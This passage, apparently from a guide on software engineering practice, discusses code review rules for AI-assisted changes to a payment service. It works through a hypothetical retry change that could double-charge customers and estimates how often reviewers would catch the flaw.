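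Rules that slow people down encourage workarounds. Ana could split a risky change into small pieces that each look safe, or call it an emergency. Managers can also displace human review without breaking any rule. *Level Up!* cites a mid-sized company that ordered its engineers to double their output with AI. The review load rose accordingly, and AI review largely replaced human review.

A team can make people less tempted to evade its rules by applying the strictest ones to only a small part of the code and reviewing changes there quickly. It should also count emergency merges and measure how long people wait for review. If both are rising, the team needs more reviewers or fewer changes, and another rule will probably make things worse.

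### The retry change under new rules

Suppose Ana's team adopts five rules for the payment service and leaves the rest of its code under lighter ones:

1. A person other than the invoker must approve every change.
2. The invoker answers a short list of questions about payments and states what nobody has checked.
3. One named reviewer takes each change, with a limit of six a day.
4. The reviewer reads the change before seeing any AI review.
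5. The invoker is the backup for on-call engineers if the change fails within a month.

Ana's agent again leaves out the guard. When she fills in her statement, she reaches a question about what happens if the bank charges the card but its reply gets lost. She may realise that the customer would pay twice. If she doesn't know, she can ask the agent, or write that nobody has checked so that Ben knows where to look.

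The team would therefore most likely catch the flaw before Ben opened the diff. Suppose Ana has a 70% chance of catching it when asked the question, and Ben catches 60% of the flaws she misses. Together they would catch 88%. In the other 12% of cases, Chen still gets a call at night, but Ana is available and her statement shows what she believed about lost replies.

If the payment service gets three of the team's 30 daily changes, Ben needs an hour a day to review them properly, half the time he has. Ana needs perhaps ten minutes for each of her changes. That much time seems reasonable for code that can charge thousands of people twice, but it would be too much for a change to a button's colour.

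Most of the benefit comes from a question that somebody wrote because they already knew about double charging. Ana's statement would help much less with a danger nobody on the team had thought of. The team would then depend mainly on Ben having the time, the knowledge and a reason to read the code closely.
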